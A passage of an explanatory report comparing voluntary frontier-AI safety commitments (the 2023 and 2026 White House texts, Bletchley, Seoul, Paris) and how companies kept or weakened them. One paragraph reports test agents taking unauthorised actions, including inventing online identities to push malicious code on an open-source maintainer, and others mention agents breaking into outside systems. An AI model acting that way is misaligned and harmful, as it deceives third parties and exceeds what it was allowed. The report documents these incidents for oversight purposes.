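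In August 2026 the government also had an unpublished framework for reviewing models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which the model would sit in a high-security environment and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. The review would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, a subject the 2023 pledges barely touched. But companies that release their weights openly could not tell whether their models were eligible, and outsiders could not hold anyone to the framework's rules without seeing them.

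### The two texts compared

| | Commitments of 2023 | Joint Commitment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, over three rounds | Six |
| Models covered | New models above a stated level of capability | Frontier models, in training and in deployment |
| Scrutiny by outsiders | External red-teaming of models | External assessment of the company's controls |
| Responsibility inside the company | Trust and safety teams, insider-threat detection | Internal oversight team and independent board committee |
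| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | None in the four layers |
| Risk level that stops a release | None | None |
| Relation to law | Apply until regulation on the same issues takes effect | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |
| Penalty for breach | None | None announced |

The 2023 text covers more subjects and is more specific about some, such as watermarks and rewards for finding vulnerabilities. The 2026 text is clearer about who inside a company should be responsible. Two outside reviewers with access to a company's records could easily agree on whether it had hired an external evaluator or set up a board committee. They would be much less likely to agree on whether its controls were "robust", or whether it had "empowered" its trust and safety team, as the 2023 pledge required.

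Anyone could check the 2023 pledges, as Wang and colleagues did, but only against documents that the companies had chosen to publish. An auditor under the 2026 accord may see logs, test results and internal warnings, but does not have to report on them to the public. With little effort, each company could combine this access with public checking by publishing the auditor's name, the questions the auditor asked and a summary of the answers, with anything useful to an attacker removed.

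Neither text sets a penalty, but the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish deceptive promises applies to both. The 2026 signatories declared in writing that each company was committed to the controls, so a company that never hired an auditor would have made a fairly clear false statement. A court might still doubt that the statement had misled any consumer. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI, and Duball noted that he left out the FTC. Trump was talking mainly about people who misuse models, so the omission is only a weak sign of how the government would treat a company that broke the accord.

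In practice, President Trump would be the most likely to criticize a breach, as the only signatory who does not run one of the companies. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, received in 2025. The Straits Times reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave it $25 million. An enforcer with no stake in the companies' goodwill would be more credible, though the donations do not show that Trump would overlook a broken promise.

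### A quick start or legal liability

Zuckerberg and Amodei, both signatories, called the accord a start, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

There is a decent argument for starting this way, since models were already breaking into other organisations' systems, Congress was deadlocked, and six companies could agree to a page of promises immediately. Wang and colleagues, who have criticisms of pledges, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim at something other than minimising legal risk. A joint promise may also reduce competitive pressure, since a developer is more willing to spend time on audits if its main rivals do the same. That benefit is smaller if rivals can't see one another's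 audits or if important developers haven't signed.

However, five of the six companies had made a similar start in 2023, when they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The 2026 accord includes no review of how well they kept that promise. Some of the new text may also restate existing duties. California already required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a promise of internal controls probably changed little for them. The external assessments and board committees are more likely to add something, depending on what each company already had in place.

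Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the risks would fall only through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers. He said Americans currently bear the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions.

The argument for liability is that a company that does not pay for the damage its agent does to strangers will spend too little on preventing it. If courts make the company pay, it has a reason to find precautions that work, and no official has to specify them in advance. That is useful in a field where, according to Johnson, recent legislative proposals were already out of date. Liability would also give the audits more weight, because a plaintiff could try to use an ignored finding, or the lack of an audit, as evidence of carelessness.

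But liability normally applies after someone is harmed, and the worst harms developers warn about could exceed what any company could pay. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the damage, or that reasonable care would have prevented it. Pascal also asked for regulation, which can require precautions before anything goes wrong.

Existing law already puts some pressure on AI companies to be careful. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws would apply. A company in that position cannot tell how careful it must be, and the accord does not help, because it sets no standard of adequate control.

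## The Bletchley and Seoul summits: what companies promised and what they did

The main commitment companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was to hold back a model above a set level of risk, a promise missing from both White House texts. Six months earlier, at Bletchley Park, ministers and executives had reached a looser understanding that governments would test new models before release.

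### What the Bletchley participants agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit (Hughes, *UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The declaration contained no promises from companies. It recognised a consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI and on the need to act together, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

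The testing understanding came the next day from a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement, records that they "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and acknowledged that testing should take place before and after deployment. It did not oblige any company to hand over a model, or specify how early testers would get one or what they could do with it.

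British ministers described the result in stronger terms. The UK government (2023) announced a "ground-breaking plan" in a press release, and in a statement on the UK Parliament website it welcomed companies' commitments to allow testing before deployment. A company that later withheld a model from such testing would therefore have broken the promise ministers attributed to it without violating the published text.

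### What access the British institute got

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the institute reported "real engagement" from leading companies and said it had tested one frontier model before deployment. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to giving the UK AI Safety Institute early access to their models, according to *Safety first?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society. The report cites press coverage indicating that three of the four had not given the safety institute the access it requested to their latest models. Testers who did get access could usually only send prompts to the model and could not inspect its training data, and they had no power to block a release.

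Access improved afterwards. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the Institute's director, says the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025). It was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their agreements with the British government, and had a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The Institute also tests models that are already public, so the total doesn't show how many it received before release. Some of the work clearly helped developers. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, the Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to get around a model's safeguards.

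The government has not always disclosed which companies cooperate. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in Parliament whether the Institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July he told Parliament that the Institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Those are three of the nine companies at the Bletchley session. Others may have given access too, but Narayan was defending the voluntary system and had good reason to name them.

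The Institute's tests that month showed why governments want to examine models themselves. In 122 runs with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it recorded 19 actions it had not authorised. One agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The Institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so ordinary users would not have faced the same behaviour. The tests also exposed people outside the Institute to the agents, a risk that government testers must guard against just as companies must.

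In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that the Institute regained access after 17 days. The request was awkward for Britain but did not obviously contradict the Bletchley text, in which governments recognised a role in seeing that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models are developed in the United States.

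The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It listed the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten gaps in British policy.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory testing. He argued that Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is a real risk for a country that imports most of its advanced AI. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out that Britain is a market of nearly 70 million people, so a developer that stayed out would also lose customers. Had testing been a legal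 duty in September, companies that followed the White House's request would have had to delay their British releases.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, where the frameworks were due.

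The companies promised to publish a safety framework covering eight clauses. The middle column below summarizes the text archived by AGORA, and the last column shows where that text leaves decisions to the company.

| Clause | Promise | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate" |
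| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them and check whether a model has breached them | The company sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the safeguards |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | The company judges how much risk remains |
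| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
| VI | Follow clauses I to V, and assign roles, responsibilities and resources | The company decides what is sufficient |
| VII | Be open with the public about implementation | Exceptions for information that would increase risk or is commercially sensitive |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Outsiders take part "if at all" |

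Clauses II to IV apply in sequence. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model can do so. Under clause III, the company might add a filter that blocks such requests, and it must then estimate the remaining risk. If that risk is still above the threshold and no other safeguard lowers it enough, clause IV requires the company not to release the model. If the danger would exist even without a release, for instance because someone might steal the model, the company must stop developing it.

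This promise is much more demanding than anything in the White House pledges, because keeping it could require a company to give up an entire product. But the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result.

Two provisions outside the numbered clauses further weaken the Seoul commitments. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so they may not cover a company whose models are slightly behind its rivals'. The July 2023 wording of the White House pledges had the same gap. The companies can also let their approaches "evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

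### How many companies published a framework

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, made the first count nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, according to the group's press release (The Midas Project, 2025). It also gave six companies an F. If those six were all among the ten, the other four had complied in part. Publication did not guarantee a good grade, because the group also judged quality, and the highest grade it awarded was Anthropic's B-.

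*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, records whether companies have published safety frameworks. By December 2025 it listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six companies had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put the other two in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

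*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour their promise. Most of its disagreement with METR is over IBM and Samsung. The underlying facts appear to be the same, but the failure rate is 30% or 40% depending on whether a general governance summary or an on-device policy deserves partial credit.

The status of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited it with publishing a framework and putting it into practice, but METR listed it as having none at about the same time. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that neither Z.ai nor Mistral has a public framework.

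| Count | Date of evidence | Signatories examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | 6 fulfilled every component, 10 did not |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | November 2025 | 20 | 12 published, 8 did not |
| METR | December 2025 | 20 | 12 published, 6 did not, 2 published something else |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 7 | 5 published, 2 did not |

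The original sixteen have improved modestly. By METR's count, ten of them had a framework at the end of 2025. The 2026 figures cover only seven signatories, so they can't show whether Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute has published one since. They show that Mistral and Z.ai were almost sixteen months late. Mistral had taken part in the Bletchley testing session as well as signing at Seoul, and the Institute ranked it last of nine developers for overall safety.

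Companies faced no formal consequence for publishing their frameworks late or not at all. Neither government removed a company from the list for missing the deadline, and the commitments contain no procedure for doing so.

### Can an outsider tell when a model crosses a threshold?

A company could publish a framework on time and still omit key parts of what it had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood that December. Nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published the core of what they promised in clauses II and IV, even ignoring how strong the wording is.

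The companies' risk thresholds are often vaguely worded. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The definition usefully specifies the user and the baseline, but two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the assistance was meaningful.

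A trial could settle much of that disagreement. One group of novices would attempt harmless stand-ins for the laboratory steps with the model's help, another would attempt them without it, and the framework would set in advance how large a difference counts. Anthropic ran similar trials on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Future of Life Institute reported that no company had run them on the flagship models in its 2026 index.

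Some frameworks contain numbers, but most of them describe the size of the harm. xAI's framework covers events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An engineer could not use these figures to decide what score on which test should stop a release.

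Companies have a reasonable defence of qualitative thresholds. Microsoft's framework says they offer "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young. A precise threshold based on a poor test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But the Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and flexible thresholds make that assessment much harder for anyone outside the company.

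Researchers at SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice from its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where other industries already have established practices. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

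Weak governance matters because someone has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. The people who would lose most from a delay at either company may therefore also make the final decision on whether it is necessary.

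### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns transparency. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". It published a longer report in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The signatories objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing and Google's refusal to confirm whether the British institute had taken part.

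Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It had called the March release a "preview" and had said in May that a detailed technical report would come with the final version. Its spokesperson also said that the Institute and other outside testers had carried out safety checks on the model. But Time magazine reported that the Institute had not received the model before release.

Google can defend its timing by pointing to the wording of the commitments. The companies promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but did not promise to do so by the day of release, and they never defined deployment. The defence is not very attractive, since the public could use the preview for months while the full report was unpublished. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule.

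The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Clause VIII says a company is supposed to explain how governments and others help assess its models, and commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a tester's name. Google could have confirmed the Institute's role in one sentence in March, but declined to do so until after the letter.

Other companies published less than critics expected. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and pointed out that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the definition in the Seoul text. Under that definition, a company can take a widely used model outside the commitments by releasing a better one.

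### Stopping only if rivals stop

Clause IV makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. Several companies have since written such an exception into their own frameworks.

Google's February 2025 framework stated that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google's reason was that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer of highly capable models uses them. If one company guards its model and another leaves an equally dangerous one unprotected, thieves will take the second. In its own framework of the same month, Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", which suggests that cost could excuse it from fully protecting a dangerous model.

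OpenAI's April 2025 version also lets the company adjust requirements in response to competitors, according to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute. In the framework that METR examined in December, Meta still promised to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. By the following June, the Institute listed Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, but an outside panel of seven experts made the finding from published documents.

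Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its promise had been the best known. METR's *Published company policies* shows that the company published the first such policy in September 2023 and had revised it three times by May 2025. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider a pause, depending in part on what competitors do. Four more versions followed within the year.

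In the first half of 2026, Anthropic publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under the same verifiable terms. Anthropic apparently reasoned that a careful company that stops alone would lose its lead to less careful ones and leave the world no safer. OpenAI also endorsed having the option, within days of Anthropic.

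Anthropic also added obligations. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its systems and how it decided whether to continue development, and it provides for outside review of these reports. Readers can learn more from them than from a promise to pause that the company has never had to keep. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies, a B-, though one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

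The argument about rivals is serious. Companies backed away from their deepest promise, as the tariff model of Downs and colleagues would predict, and the Seoul commitments contain no penalty for doing so. But companies were already competing in May 2024, when they signed clause IV without a condition. The argument is also stronger for a model no more dangerous than those already available. If a company believes its new model poses an intolerable risk, releasing it adds to the danger whatever competitors do.

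If every developer waits for the others to stop, none of them will. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. Each company can relax its standards a little because its rivals have done so, which unintentionally lowers standards across the industry.

It is debatable whether these revisions break the Seoul commitments. The commitments let companies change their "approaches" if they publish their reasons, and take "other relevant risk factors" into account when they define a threshold. A lawyer could argue that competitors' conduct is one of these factors. The promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model is harder to treat as an approach, because the thresholds and safeguards are meant to ensure that companies keep it. No court or committee has the authority to decide the question.

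### What the Seoul commitments changed

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the time, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had documents of this kind when they signed. For these three companies, signing mainly added a promise to continue what they had begun.

The evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies did is stronger for those that published their first framework after the summit. Seven of the original signatories did so: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the known frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Meta published its framework in the week before the Paris summit. The fixed deadline and public list of signatories probably led some companies to write a framework they would otherwise have postponed or never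 written.

Few non-signatories are suitable for comparison, because most large American developers signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and neither had a framework by June 2026. The three Chinese signatories had not published one by late 2025 either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers.

The commitments probably had less effect on what companies did with their models. No company is known to have cancelled a model because of clause IV. The clause may still have had an effect, since a company could have quietly fixed a dangerous model. But the companies that weakened their pause pledges did so as their models became more capable, when the clause was more likely to matter.

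Frameworks published since mid-2025 are even harder to credit to Seoul, because companies were also preparing for new laws. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic now has a voluntary policy for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human survival, and a separate compliance framework for incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures.

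## Summits after Seoul: Paris, New Delhi and the Paris Call of 2026

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next summit to publish their safety frameworks. France hosted that summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By then it had given the event a different purpose, and called it the AI Action Summit instead of using Britain's earlier name, the AI Safety Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the main themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI.

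The French summit was also far larger. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments there. A big meeting suits a host looking for investors, but CSIS notes that the size also made agreement much harder.

### What the Paris statement did with the earlier promises

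Governments and companies had previously agreed to define "red lines" for AI in Paris, according to TVC News. These were levels of risk that would require safeguards internationally. Shared red lines would have gone further than the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. Under the Seoul text, if two developers find that their models give a novice the same amount of help with a biological weapon, one may call the result intolerable and the other acceptable. A shared red line would put both under the same obligation.

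The summit's closing statement contains no red lines. The fifth of its six paragraphs covers the earlier commitments. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". This wording only acknowledges that the commitments exist. The signatories did not endorse them, ask which companies had published a framework, or set a date for checking.

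At the summit, nine countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. These practical results may be useful, but they have little to do with the severe risks that the Seoul frameworks are meant to cover.

Discussion of safety continued in Paris, but outside the main venue. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes presentations on company safety frameworks that participants hastily organised in hotels around the city. CSIS reports that many of the Seoul signatories had met their commitments, but none presented its framework at the summit itself. They used the stage to show new products instead.

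This was a missed chance to check the frameworks with very little effort. The deadline had just passed, the documents were new, and heads of government were in the same building as the companies. A one-hour session in which each signatory explained its thresholds would have embarrassed those that had none, but instead a campaign group made the first count.

### Who signed in 2025, and who refused

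The Canadian copy of the Paris declaration lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India both signed. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and calls the declaration the most inclusive of the first three summits. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories, and the governments' declaration at Seoul had 11, mostly from the West.

Some organisations other than governments also signed. The list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes the Partnership on AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European consumer organisation BEUC and one AI company, Hugging Face. No leading developer of frontier models is on the list.

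The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. The American government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hasty legislation could kill AI. The statement contained no legislation, so his speech is better evidence of the administration's general attitude than of its objection to this text.

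A spokesperson for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer, quoted by TVC News, said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The first complaint is fair. The second is odder, because the statement covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain hosted the first of those summits. Still, an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon is a security problem even if the model behind it is a civilian product, and the statement barely addresses such risks. Britain also told reporters that it would sign only what was in its national interest, according to the Reuters story by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, but that does not help to identify its reason for not signing.

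Several safety advocates shared the British view. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because the text was vague, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits and more use of existing bodies such as GPAI.

### New Delhi and the September call

The summits continued regardless. India hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, which produced its own declaration and a set of company commitments. The Paris Call of November 2026 lists efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, a session of the UN Security Council and a declaration from that September. It does not mention New Delhi, which is a small sign that the summit's texts have since counted for little in safety diplomacy.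 The evidence is weak, however, because the list also omits Bletchley, which was clearly relevant. The comparison of texts below does not include New Delhi, so it cannot settle whether the commitments made there were firmer or looser than Seoul's.

On 21 September, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with the support of leaders from more than 20 countries. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, the signatories called for safety tests before deployment, independent evaluations and a study of whether to create an international oversight mechanism. Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia were among the first to sign, but France, Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China were not.

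### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Seven weeks later President Macron held a meeting of his own at the Élysée Palace, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Brad Smith and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026.

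The text provides no penalty for a breach and gives nobody the authority to rule that one has occurred, so it is soft law and binds no one legally. Some of its verbs still promise more than others. A signatory that "commits" to something can later be accused of not doing it, while one that "recognizes" the value of something has promised nothing. The table follows the wording in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

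| Subject | Who | Verb | Promise or recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Promise, with no date |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format | All | "agree to publish" | Promise |
| Following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Promise |
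| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Promise |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | "commit to ... support" | Promise, but only "where appropriate" |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Promise |
| Continuous risk management, monitoring and internal red-teaming | Developers | "recognize the importance" | Recognition |
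| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Recognition |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Recognition |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | All | "are committed to", then "recognize the value" | Promise in general, recognition in detail |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Promise |

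The clearest promise is that developers will be able to stop any model operation within their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering these stages matters because many of the worrying incidents of 2026 happened before release, when agents under test broke into outside systems. An inspector could check compliance by asking an engineer to halt a running model and timing how long it takes.

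The words "within their control" reasonably limit the promise, because once a company has released a model's weights for download, it can't shut down the copies on other people's computers. But the Paris Call has no rule on when developers must shut a system down. If an agent in training breaks into another company's server, its developer must be able to stop it, but could let it run without breaking the promise.

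The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second phrase is more damaging, because a company that has never let outsiders examine its models before release could argue that refusing them is its existing practice. Elsewhere the signatories promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without any such exception, but in a passage addressed to everyone. A developer that wanted to refuse would naturally rely on the sentence written for developers.

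That general passage also contains the strongest words in the document, "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". This promise would add something only where an authority recognises a voluntary technical standard without making it compulsory, because a signatory would then have promised to follow a standard that its rivals could ignore. Where national law already requires a test, the company has to run it whether or not it signed, and where a country has no standard, there is nothing to comply with.

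The text doesn't specify which country's authorities count. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the American government did not sign. The companies could take the phrase to mean American authorities or the authorities in every country where they sell. The practical difference is large, and nobody is responsible for deciding which reading applies.

The common evaluation framework could be the most valuable part. At present two laboratories may test for the same danger in different ways, so their results can't be compared. A standard format and a public repository would let a government without its own testing institute read what others had found. The repository "could encompass" test protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. But the signatories did not decide who would run it or when it would open, and each of them can presumably decide which of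 its findings are too sensitive to publish. They also mention the role that the existing international network of government testers "can play", but assign it no task.

The first sentence of the passage on incidents commits all signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the weaker detail that follows, they recognise only the value of strengthening existing arrangements and "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company that hid a serious incident would have acted against the first sentence but broken no specific rule, because the text does not define a reportable incident, set a time limit for reporting or specify who should receive the report.

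Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers. They will offer confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The main difficulty is that although an engineer in San Francisco could perhaps send a warning to an office in London or Paris, neither government controls whether an American employer may dismiss her for it. Developers merely recognise the importance of the corresponding company duty to have reporting lines that protect internal researchers.

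### The list of signatories

Official lists of the signatories differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), dated 9 November, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and is open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, has nine states and nine companies.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
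|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | No such category |

The Dutch list is later and a better guide. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from it without explanation, and may have withdrawn or been left out through a clerical error. The missing civil society groups are easier to explain, since the Dutch page lists only leaders and chief executives. Press reports tended to repeat the earlier figures. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc still counted six countries and ten companies.

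The wording also differs slightly between versions. In the Canadian version, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch version. The addition is significant because verification would mean that somebody checks whether the promises are kept, but none of the commitments that follow addresses it.

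The missing signatories matter more than the discrepancies. The United States did not sign, although Bessent had joined the discussion, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had signed at Seoul and had signed President Trump's accord only six weeks before, so they have no general objection to safety pledges. They may have disliked something in this text or hesitated to join a declaration that their own government had declined. The second explanation is less convincing because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American companies and did sign.

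Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only five are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Samsung, xAI and all the Chinese signatories are missing. The other four companies on the list did not sign in Seoul, and they are not obvious replacements. Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models and Synthesia makes video tools, so much of the section for "developers of frontier models" may not apply to them.

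Mistral's signature also shows that breaking a promise has few consequences. The company still had no public safety framework in June 2026, and the declaration it signed in November includes praise for the Seoul commitments as groundwork but no assessment of whether the signatories have kept them.

### No shared risk limits

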